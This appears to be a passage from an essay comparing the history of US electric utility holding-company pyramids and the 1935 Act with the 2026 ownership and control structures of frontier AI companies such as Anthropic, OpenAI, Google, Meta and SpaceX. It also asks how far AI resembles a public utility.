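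The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Generating costs could have fallen by anything from about 2 to 24 points, and Pérez-González acknowledges that the efficiency gain might be under 10%. Utilities that lost their parent companies did not spend noticeably more on administration, which is some evidence against the holding companies' claim that small utilities could not afford their own specialists.

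The main weakness is that distance might have helped utilities in other ways. Electric Bond and Share's distant properties included utilities in Florida, Texas and Arizona, which grew quickly after the war, and a growing utility can install new, efficient plant sooner. When Pérez-González allowed for each company's size and its state's population, the estimated effect on total output fell by more than half, but the gain in output from the same inputs did not change. This makes growth a less likely explanation for that gain, although population is only a rough measure of how fast demand for power grew.

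Utilities in the more efficient half before 1940 became more productive and lost less power after they left their groups, while gains in the less efficient half were too small to distinguish from zero. Pérez-González suggests that the groups had held back their best utilities to support weaker ones. He also found that holding companies were better at avoiding tax. In states that taxed corporate income, utilities borrowed less after leaving a group, so they deducted less interest.

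### Lower prices at some utilities

Independence did not clearly lower prices for customers in general, at least by 1960. Profits and dividends rose, so shareholders seem to have kept much of the savings.

The exception was utilities from groups that had challenged the Act in court. After they became independent, their prices were about 30% lower than those of comparable utilities that stayed in groups, and their efficiency improved. Pérez-González concludes that the groups were mainly protecting profits taken from customers, possibly through overpriced service contracts. If the groups had gone to court because they ran their utilities unusually well, the utilities should have done worse after leaving them.

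The 30% figure is uncertain, and the true fall could be anywhere from 2% to almost half. Cheap federal power may also explain part of the fall. Electric Bond and Share had utilities in the Pacific Northwest, where federal dams began selling low-priced electricity in the same period. Those utilities were far from New York, so the estimated effect of independence could include price cuts that the dams caused.

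### What investors expected in 1935

Investors at the time thought the Act would hurt them. *The Public Utility Pyramids* (Mahoney, 2012) found that shares in both the top holding companies and their subsidiaries fell after key events in Congress that made passage look more likely, and rose after those that made it look less likely.

This kind of research, called an event study, assumes that share prices quickly reflect all public information, according to a Public Utilities Fortnightly article on utility mergers. Suppose a utility's shares usually rise and fall by the same percentage as the market. If the market gains 1% on the day of a vote and the shares lose 2%, the researcher attributes a 3% loss to the vote.

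The parents' shares fell, as one would expect, since the parents stood to lose their fees and their control. The subsidiaries' shares fell too. Outsiders owned part of many subsidiaries, and if the parent was draining money from the company, they should have welcomed a law that would remove it. Mahoney takes the fall in the subsidiaries' shares as support for the view that these outside shareholders benefited from having a controlling parent.

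Mahoney and Pérez-González can both be right, partly because Mahoney used share prices, which reflect what investors expect, and Pérez-González measured what happened. In 1935 nobody could know that the breakup would take until the early 1950s or that demand for power would boom after the war. Even investors who foresaw the gains would not have valued them highly, because at an interest rate of 7%, a dollar due in fifteen years is worth 36 cents today.

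The studies also compare different things. The fall in share prices reflects everything investors disliked about the bill, including federal control over new securities and the risk of more laws like it. Pérez-González compares utilities that left their groups with utilities that stayed, but both were subject to the Act, so his method cannot detect harm that it did equally to all of them. Mahoney's results don't measure effects on customers. A parent could have benefited a subsidiary's shareholders by helping the company avoid taxes or charge more. Records of output and costs are better evidence than investors' forecasts for judging whether utilities worked better after the breakup.

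### Why pyramids disappeared elsewhere

Pyramids became rare across the American economy, including in industries that the 1935 Act did not cover, so utility pyramids might have disappeared even without the Act.

Roosevelt had chosen to restructure the utilities instead of relying on a tax, but in 1935 Congress also began taxing dividends that one company paid to another. The economist Randall Morck argued that this tax quickly made pyramids too expensive. Bank and Cheffins (2010) respond in *The Corporate Pyramid Fable* that the tax was far too small to do that. From 1936, companies paid the 15% corporate tax on only 15% of the dividends they received, an effective rate of 2.25%. At that rate, $100 in dividends taxed at three levels of a pyramid would shrink to about $93.40.

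Bank and Cheffins also followed 424 cases in which one company owned at least 10% of the common stock of another listed company. From 1936 to 1938, the owner sold enough to fall below the 10% reporting threshold in only 40 of them. They think there were few pyramids to dismantle outside the utilities. Among the country's 200 largest nonfinancial companies in 1929, 14 of the 52 utilities had a pyramid structure, compared with 10 of the 106 industrial companies. In their view, the 1935 Act ended the utility pyramids. Brooks (2010), in *The Corporate Pyramid Fable*, a review of their article, quotes their suggestion that well-developed financial markets explain most of the rarity of pyramids outside the utilities.

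*The Great Pyramids of America* (2013), a working paper by Kandel, Kosenko, Morck and colleagues, found many more pyramids. It counted any set of three or more listed companies under one ultimate owner as a business group. By that definition, groups held over 40% of corporate assets in 1940 and about 10% in 1950, and only about one group in five was mainly in utilities. The paper attributes the decline to several reforms together, including the 1935 Act, stronger shareholder rights and a dividend tax that later rose well above its starting rate. Bank and Cheffins's ownership data stop in 1938, so they are good evidence against a rapid collapse but not against a slower effect of the tax.

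Both papers agree about utilities. Kandel and colleagues found that the average utility-focused group shrank from four levels in 1940 to two in 1950, in line with the Act's limit. Of the 900 companies of all kinds that left business groups between 1937 and 1950, 149 were on the SEC's list of companies it was restructuring. The Act therefore explains only a minority of the departures across the economy, but it almost certainly explains why utility pyramids disappeared so completely.

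### The case for repeal

The Act kept restricting holding companies long after the pyramids were gone. In 1982 the SEC told Congress that keeping the Act amounted to a judgment that the industry should keep the structure that seemed best in 1935. By the late 1990s the Act fully regulated only 12 groups, nine in electricity and three in gas, down from more than 200 when it began. Geddes (1998), in *Time to Repeal the Public Utility Holding Company Act*, argued that its costs had come to exceed its benefits.

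Geddes's argument about investors is the most convincing. In 1935 utilities kept their accounts in many different ways, and outsiders often couldn't make sense of them. By the 1990s companies had to follow common accounting standards, and rating agencies and pension funds examined their finances, which made it harder to hide debts in a pyramid of holding companies.

He also thought the Act protected bad managers. When a company performs badly, its share price falls, and another company can buy it and replace its managers. All nine hostile bids for utilities between 1960 and 1986 failed. Geddes cites a study that attributes six of the failures to the Act's procedures. A bidder from another industry would have had to register with the SEC and sell its unrelated businesses, and a utility in a distant state would have faced the one-system rule.

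Geddes's third argument was that a utility operating in many states could spread its risks, depending less on any one fuel supplier or on the decisions of any one state commission. This benefits shareholders, but it weakens each commission's power over the company, as the Senate committee had feared in 1935.

The final argument for repeal was competition. Congress had already loosened the Act in 1992, when it let holding companies buy wholesale-only power plants without SEC approval. Geddes expected competition to spread to households and make the fear of monopoly irrelevant. But the wires remained a monopoly, and in 2000 Enron and other traders manipulated California's new power market. The crisis that followed did $40 billion to $50 billion of damage, according to Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026). Better disclosure also did not address Congress's other worry, the holding companies'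 size and political power.

### After the repeal

Congress repealed the Act in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, effective February 2006. The repeal ended the limits on regions, layers and unrelated businesses, along with the ban on company donations to political campaigns. Holding companies still faced more regulation than in 1929. Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the successor to the Federal Power Commission, and the state commissions access to holding companies' books, which the states had lacked in Insull's day. FERC also got more authority over mergers, and many state commissions can still block one. Hawaii's commission rejected a takeover by NextEra, the parent of Florida Power and Light, in 2016.

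The repeal allowed Berkshire Hathaway, the investor Warren Buffett's company, to take voting control of MidAmerican, an energy holding company based in Iowa. Berkshire already owned most of MidAmerican's economic value but had kept just under 10% of the votes, the level at which the Act would have made it a holding company. It took control within days of the repeal, and a few weeks later MidAmerican bought PacifiCorp, which serves parts of six western states. Under the old rules, Berkshire would have had to choose between its utilities and its insurance, railroad and retail investments.

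Mergers had already begun under the Act, so the repeal was not their only cause. In 2000 the SEC let Insull's old Chicago company combine with Philadelphia's utility to form Exelon, although the two cities are more than 600 miles apart. After the repeal, Exelon added the utilities that serve Baltimore, Washington and Atlantic City, the last of which had belonged to the Electric Bond and Share group in the 1930s. By the Edison Electric Institute's count, the United States had nearly 100 publicly traded electric companies in the mid-1990s, about 65 when Congress repealed the Act and about 40 by the early 2020s. The number fell at least as fast in the decade before the repeal as afterward.

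Investor-owned utilities now serve roughly 70% of American electricity customers, and nearly all the large ones belong to holding companies. But ownership is much less concentrated than it was before the Act. The three largest groups produced 44.5% of private companies' power around 1930, whereas Exelon, one of the largest today, serves well under a tenth of the country's customers. Today's groups also have fewer layers. A typical parent owns all of a utility's common stock, so unlike the owners of the old pyramids, it cannot control the company with a small fraction of the capital.

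The repeal's effect on customers' bills is unclear. Phenomenal World reports that household rates at investor-owned utilities rose 93% between 2000 and 2024, from 8.53 to 16.50 cents per kilowatt-hour. Consumer prices rose about 82% over the same period, so most of the increase was ordinary inflation. Publicly owned utilities charged less every year, even before the repeal, and the gap widened sharply only after 2020. If mergers had been the main cause, the gap would probably have widened sooner.

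## Who controls the frontier AI companies in 2026

The founders of several frontier AI companies have kept control without owning most of the stock, unlike the parent companies of today's utilities. They use special classes of stock instead of the layers of holding companies used to control early utilities. At Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX, as in the early utilities, the people who elect the directors are often not the people with the largest claim on the profits.

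### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that it and some existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Those shares are roughly 6% of the company, which was worth about $1.5 trillion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

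Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns with the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, not people harmed by the company's models.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October to sell shares, sets out five classes of stock:

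| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
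| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

At Anthropic, the general vote decides shareholder proposals and elects three of the seven directors. The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, enough to win it alone, and new shares cannot dilute it. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company.

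The trust elects the other four directors. It has five trustee seats, one of them vacant at the time of the listing, and its members have no financial stake in Anthropic. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

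The trust has power only through the directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. To stop a model's release, they would need four directors willing to do it, or would have to replace those who refused. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*) that he found nothing in the prospectus requiring management to defer to the board on such a decision.

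The trust's majority is also thin. In early October, one of its four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. The trustees had the right to a majority but did not use it for about five months. Zinner adds that one of the four seats now needs a further approval, so a dispute over that seat could produce the same three-to-three split.

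### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, investors could end the trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who worked on the design, describes the power of a stockholder supermajority as a check on the trustees. The required majority would rise as the technology grew more powerful. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust. The company's charter had no such provision, and nobody could convert the trust's stock to ordinary shares without the trust's consent. From this, loops infers that the power to end the trust was probably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

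The listing moved power toward the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, outside investors cannot overrule the trustees, but the founders can if enough employees support them. Employees who hold Anthropic stock would gain from choices that raise its price, so they may not be neutral.

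The trust's position becomes much stronger once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone, because the trust would still elect most of the board and no single holder would have a majority of the general vote. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The filing also covers the possibility that someone else acquires the trust's stock. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit purpose.

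For now, the founders also have a role in choosing directors. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent committees. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the nominating committee. The trustees must notify that committee before appointing a new trustee.

### The OpenAI Foundation

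OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and later raised money through a commercial arm. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received 26% of the company. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, had roughly 27% after the restructuring, and employees and other investors held the rest. New shares issued since then will have reduced these percentages unless the holders bought more.

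At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held equity worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). But its control comes from separate Class N stock, which gives it almost complete power over who sits on the company's board. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the board. OpenAI's Class N stock is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's, which has a claim on profits and no general vote.

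If the Foundation sold its stake, OpenAI would have no owner in Hansmann's sense, and the Foundation would have little financial reason to make sure the company ran efficiently. The people who designed the OpenAI and Anthropic structures accept that weaker incentive because they want somebody who can give up profit for safety.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, reviewed the restructuring and attached conditions. Under its agreement with California, the Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove every director of the company. Its Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Below that committee, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model.

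Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they often have to supervise themselves. Exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026 and attends company board meetings without a vote.

OpenAI has filed initial paperwork to sell shares to the public. Bracy's coalition of nonprofits and labor groups wants the SEC to delay the sale until OpenAI discloses more about the risks of its structure. She also reports that California's attorney general has an open investigation into the company. A critic quoted by Fortune said that if the structure lowered the price investors would pay, it would not surprise him if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement.

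### The firing and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that then controlled OpenAI used its formal power to fire Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. No shareholder could overrule the decision, including Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board.

Altman returned four days later. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and investors had pressed for his return. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board, although nobody had the legal right to vote them out.

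OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its staff. When banks took control of Insull's top companies in 1932, the power plants stayed in place. Much of OpenAI's value, however, lay in employees who could leave, and Microsoft had the money and computers to put them to work. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on LessWrong, cites the case as a warning that real power in an AI company may not match what is on paper.

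The 2023 crisis is less useful for predicting whether a board could stop a dangerous model. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, led to the firing. Employees might accept a delayed release more easily than the loss of a popular chief executive. The Foundation is also now backed by conditions from two state attorneys general, which the 2023 board did not have. At the Pedernales cooperative, outsiders with legal authority succeeded after members' votes had failed.

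### Google, Meta and SpaceX

The other three companies have no trust or foundation above the board. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, both have a class of stock with ten votes per share that their founders mostly own. Suppose the founders hold a fraction x of the voting shares, all with ten votes, and everyone else has one vote per share. The founders have half the votes when:

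**10x = 1 − x, so x = 1/11, or about 9.1%**

Alphabet has a class of stock with no votes, which reduces the share of the company needed to control it. If half of a company's shares had no votes and the rest had either one vote or ten, ten-vote shares making up about 4.5% of all the shares would be enough for a majority. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a little over half of Alphabet's votes, so they can elect its whole board if they agree. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes in 2025 with around 13% of its shares, so he could elect its board on his own.

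SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. The AI business is now a subsidiary called SpaceXAI. Anthropic uses that name in its prospectus, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Musk has most of SpaceX's votes through shares with extra voting power.

| Company | Who elects the board | Who has the claim on profits | Who can overrule whom |
|---|---|---|---|
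| Anthropic | The trust elects four directors, the founders in effect three | Class A and N holders, including Amazon (14.6%), Google (13.4%) and the founders (about 9%) | The trust's directors can outvote the founders' directors, but the founders and employees together can reportedly overrule the trust |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation (26%) and Microsoft (roughly 27%) after the restructuring, plus employees and other investors | The Foundation can remove directors, and its safety committee can halt a release |
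| Google (Alphabet) | Shareholders, with a majority of votes held by Page and Brin | All shareholders | No other shareholders can outvote Page and Brin if they agree |
| Meta | Shareholders, with a majority of votes held by Zuckerberg | All shareholders | No other shareholders can outvote Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Shareholders, with a majority of votes held by Musk | All shareholders | No other shareholders can outvote Musk |

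Customers have no vote at any of the five companies unless they own shares. No government has a vote either, although some proposals would give the public a stake.

### Votes per dollar

Anthropic's filing is detailed enough to compare its founders' position with that of the men at the top of the utility pyramids. Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. At $83 a share, their combined holdings were worth about $139 billion, or 9.3% of the company. Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) puts Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, which would make the total somewhat higher.

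The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. The following figures count only the votes of that share:

**votes per dollar = share of the general vote ÷ share of the company's value**

| Founders' remaining stock | Value | Share of the company | Votes per dollar (1 = one share, one vote) | Closest pyramid |
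|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $139 billion | 9.3% | 5.4 | One link (12.5%) |
| 20% | $28 billion | 1.9% | 27 | Two links (1.56%) |
| 2% | $2.8 billion | 0.19% | 270 | Three links (0.195%) |

The last column uses the earlier pyramid, in which a quarter of each company's capital carried votes. If the founders gave away 98% of their stock, the Class F share would give them as many votes per dollar of their stake as a pyramid with three links of utility companies would, which is in the range of the five utility groups that the SEC described.

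However, control of the general vote gives less power here than it did in a pyramid, because it elects only three of the seven directors, while a majority at the top of a pyramid picked every board below it. The trust elects the other four with no money at stake, but even a long chain of holding companies required some investment.

The Class F share also differs from a pyramid in carrying no debt. A fall in earnings could bankrupt the company at the top of a pyramid, but the founders would keep their share through a bad year. They would also never have to borrow to keep out a rival, as Insull did against Cyrus Eaton.

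But debt also led to Insull's removal in the end. No lender has a claim on the Class F share, so the founders' control would weaken only if they left or their agreement ended. Outside investors can at least see this arrangement because Anthropic described it on the cover of its prospectus, whereas few people could have traced the twelve companies in Hopson's chain.

A law that only limited layers of holding companies, like the 1935 Act's limit of two, would not restrict control through a single special share. Section 11's rule against an unfair division of votes would fit founders' stock much better, though regulators would have to decide whether the founders' stated mission made the arrangement fair.

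### Suppliers that own shares

Some of the companies that sell chips and computing to AI companies also own shares in them, as General Electric once owned shares in its utility customers. Alongside the public sale in November, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of nonvoting Class N stock to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip maker TSMC.

The amounts in this table come from Zinner, from Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and from KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*:

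| Supplier | Stake in Anthropic | What Anthropic owes or can borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | At least $110.0 billion for computing |
| Google | 13.4%, including about $10 billion of stock bought in November | At least $121.3 billion for computing, and up to $10 billion more in financing |
| Microsoft | Part of the $26.0 billion sale | At least $44.9 billion for computing |
| Broadcom | About $1 billion | Loans of up to $42 billion to lease its chips |
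| AMD | $2.5 billion, and up to $2.5 billion more as it delivers chips | Rent or payment for AMD chips |

Anthropic must pay the three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though payments start only as the companies deliver it. Its commitments of all kinds total roughly $900 billion over many years. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. But Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion, and the share sales added about $117 billion, so the next few years look manageable.

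These commitments work somewhat like the interest on a holding company's bonds, because they do not shrink when revenue does. Anthropic spent 55% of its $16.3 billion in revenue on computing in the first half of 2026, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). If revenue had been 20% lower and the bill the same, computing would have taken 69%. Unlike a holding-company pyramid, which has fixed bills at each level, Anthropic has only one layer of them.

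Broadcom's loans are closer to old-fashioned debt. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest compounds instead of being due in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $64.6 billion. Holding companies sometimes compounded the interest on loans to their utilities too, but they had chosen those utilities' managers.

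OpenAI has similar ties. When it restructured in 2025, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which owned more than a quarter of the company. Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI uses, agreed in early 2026 to invest $30 billion in OpenAI. In October 2025, AMD instead gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, a right that vests as OpenAI installs AMD chips and AMD's share price rises.

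Electric Bond and Share's 20.7% stake in American Power and Light gave it control. The main difference today is that Google and Amazon hold nonvoting stock in Anthropic, so they cannot choose the managers who negotiate Anthropic's contracts with them. The 10% threshold in the 1935 Act applied to votes, so neither company would automatically have been a holding company. The SEC could still have looked for a "controlling influence" in the contracts.

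Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. This rewards Anthropic for selling more, whatever its trustees think about the pace. AMD's commitment also depends on how quickly Anthropic installs its chips. The suppliers can therefore encourage growth without electing any directors. The money Google and AMD paid in November no longer has such conditions, because it replaced $12.5 billion of the conditional financing.

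### Which old abuses could return

The founders' small stake in the profits is the closest parallel to the utility pyramids. If Anthropic wasted a dollar, its founders would together lose 9.3 cents today, or about 0.2 cents if they had given away 98% of their stock. The men at the top of the utility groups used the gap between their control and their share of the profits to sell overpriced services to companies they controlled. The danger is greatest when a controlling founder also owns a business that the company deals with. Nothing in Anthropic's published arrangements suggests that its founders own a supplier.

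Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller when SpaceX bought xAI. A high price would have favored xAI's other investors, and a low price would have favored SpaceX's. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required the SEC to examine this kind of deal in advance when a holding company bought a utility. The conflict of interest does not show that the price was unfair.

Suppliers could in principle overcharge Anthropic. Google would lose only 13.4 cents through its Anthropic shares for every extra dollar it charged. But Anthropic's managers have good reason to refuse, and they can buy from Amazon and Microsoft instead. Utility managers who answered to the parent that sold the service did not have that freedom. Zinner also points out that the suppliers' contractual rights do not show that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

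Owning stock in several rivals could weaken competition. Google competes with Anthropic and owns 13.4% of it. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, much as J.P. Morgan's United Corporation held minority stakes in several large utility groups. SpaceX and Anthropic are competitors that also have a supply relationship. An investor in two rivals gains less when one takes customers from the other, so it has less reason to want them to compete. If its stock is nonvoting, it has few ways to discourage competition except through the price and availability of chips and computing.

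Valuation is harder to check. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Companies can honestly reach different figures, for example by using different dates or methods. But when suppliers' profits depend partly on the value of a customer they finance, investors need to know how the suppliers calculate that value, as they did when utility holding companies wrote up the value of their plants.

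So far nobody has shown that any of the five companies repeated the utilities' abuses through these arrangements, but this is limited reassurance, since the FTC needed years and the companies' own files to document the overcharging of the 1920s. Disclosure today is better but patchy. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found 18 relationships, only four of which were named in both sides' documents. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company, but its prospectus does not name Akamai. The omission may be legal, and the sum is small beside $900 billion, but an investor reading only the prospectus would not learn who gets the money.

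## How far frontier AI resembles an early electric utility

Founders control some AI companies much as Insull controlled his utilities, but that does not make AI a utility. The history of electric utilities is a good guide to who should own an AI company only if the two businesses can hurt people in similar ways.

People with very different aims compare AI to an electric utility. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects companies to meter intelligence like electricity, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *The AI Boom and Regulatory Compact Limits* (2026). *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, uses the comparison to argue for regulation.

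*AI as a Public Utility*, by the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman (2026), describes features that businesses regulated as utilities have tended to share. They usually provide an input to many other activities, and they tend to sell a service instead of a good that customers can trade. Something also limits competition, such as a natural monopoly, a network that gains value as more people join, or the high cost of switching suppliers. Sitaraman doesn't require a business to have every feature, and American law has at times treated grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses as utilities, so AI could lack a feature and still qualify. For decisions about ownership, which of these features AI has matters more than whether it counts as a utility.

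### An input that needs no wires

AI, like electricity, is an input to other activities. Much of ChatGPT's value lies in the code, documents and decisions that its more than 900 million weekly users produce with it. A business that goes without AI could be at a disadvantage, as businesses without electricity were.

Rural electric cooperatives overcame an obstacle to access that hardly exists for AI. Private utilities avoided farms because a mile of line might serve only three customers. An AI company doesn't build a line to each customer, so a farm with an internet connection costs it no more to serve than an office in Manhattan, and many models are free. Customers therefore have less need to own the company to get service.

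Access is a harder problem for the most capable models, which companies sometimes hold back. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that unequal access to models is making it harder for people to secure their software. But wider access can also help people misuse AI to harm others, a risk utilities did not have to consider when they supplied farmers with electricity. An owner that fought for access could therefore make safety worse.

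### Services and downloads

ChatGPT and Claude are services. Customers send requests to the provider's computers and often pay by the token, a piece of text a few letters long. The provider can raise the price or cut a customer off.

Downloadable models are closer to goods. A business that copies a model from a developer such as China's DeepSeek or Qwen can run it on its own computers, and the developer can't raise the price or take it back. The business is much like a 1920s factory that got low electricity rates because it could generate its own power. Smaller customers may not have the computers, but they can buy access from any company that hosts the model.

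Ownership is less useful for safety when people can download the model. A city could shut down its own power plant, and New York's mayor could turn off private companies' arc lights. Once strangers have copied a model onto thousands of machines, nobody can shut it down, whether the developer is a private company, a cooperative or a government.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A frontier model is expensive to train but cheap to use for each additional question. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI therefore has some features of a natural monopoly.

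Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the cost of training matters only relative to the size of the market. They compare rough costs of $1 billion to train a model like GPT-5 and $5 billion to run ChatGPT with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. The table compares those costs with the earlier example of a district with 1,000 electric customers, where the wires cost $10,000 a year and the power costs $5 per customer. It assumes that each company needs its own wires or model.

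| Companies | Cost of serving the district | Extra cost over one company | Cost of serving AI users | Extra cost over one company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15,000 | none | $6 billion | none |
| 2 | $25,000 | 67% | $7 billion | 17% |
| 5 | $55,000 | 267% | $10 billion | 67% |

By this measure, having five AI companies is no more wasteful than having two electric companies on the same street. But the $1 billion figure excludes failed experiments and most research, and Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies lose a lot of money. If the true fixed cost were $5 billion, a second company would raise the total by 50%, which is much closer to the result for wires.

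Followers in AI can also catch up cheaply. A second set of electric wires cost about as much as the first. In AI, researchers at Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. At that rate, a $1 billion model would cost about $125 million two years later. In late 2024, DeepSeek spent just over $5 million training V3, which outperformed GPT-4, a model that had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. Critics objected that the $5 million excluded DeepSeek's research costs. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure excluded research costs too, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's methods.

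They expect followers to stay about six months behind, partly because doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing, so a company with a much smaller budget can still come close. Prices suggest that rivals restrain one another. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its best public model in January 2025 and $1.25 for a better one in August. The price of household electricity took about thirty years to fall by two-thirds.

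Another argument for monopoly is that a popular model collects more data from its users, which makes the model better and attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib think this effect is weak. Since late 2024, companies have improved models largely by having them practice on problems whose answers a computer can check, and data from users adds little. But a company with more customers also has more money for computing, and that advantage doesn't depend on user data.

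Google's experience suggests that an early lead in AI is not enough to stay ahead. In 2017 it had the money, the computers and the design behind today's language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Insull, by contrast, kept control of Chicago's electricity supply once he had it. But OpenAI and Anthropic needed money from established companies, and Google now owns part of Anthropic, so the rivals are less independent than their number suggests.

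In Hansmann's theory, customer ownership is most attractive when a single supplier can exploit its customers. AI customers can choose among several close rivals, and Goldstein and Salib expect many to pay for more than one because the products differ. But suppose a business spends $200,000 a year on one model, and switching to another would cost $50,000 in rewriting and testing its software. Its supplier could charge up to 25% more for a year before switching would save the business money. This gives the supplier some power over the customer, but much less than a utility has when it owns the only wires on the street.

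The companies that supply AI developers face less competition than the developers do. Narechania and Sitaraman put Nvidia's share of the AI chip business at 80% to 95% and describe a cloud computing market dominated by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the smallest chips. These figures are a few years old, and AMD, Intel and Google have been trying to take business from Nvidia, but Goldstein and Salib agree that chips and cloud computing are more concentrated than models. Developers who use downloadable models still depend on chip suppliers. Julie Cohen, in *Public Utility for What?*, argues that the largest sets of training data are also becoming infrastructure. If the reason for public or customer ownership is to prevent monopoly, the case is stronger for computing than for the company that makes ChatGPT.

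### A service without a territory

A utility's customers lived near its wires and voted in the same city and state elections. As a result, a city could threaten to build its own plant, and the members of a rural cooperative were neighbors.

Glenn Lockwood, a critic of a 2024 proposal for public AI, objects that a utility is tied geographically to its consumers and the AI supply chain is not. A computer in Texas can answer a question from Kenya, and a model trained in China can run in Ohio. The closest parallel in electricity is the *Attleboro* case, in which neither Rhode Island nor Massachusetts could set the price of power sold between them. Congress could fill that gap, but no legislature has authority over both the United States and China. Each country can still regulate what companies sell within its borders, though such rules would be hard to enforce against a downloaded model. Joanna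 Bryson (2026), in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, accepts the comparison with utilities but thinks national competition law was enough only until about 1980.

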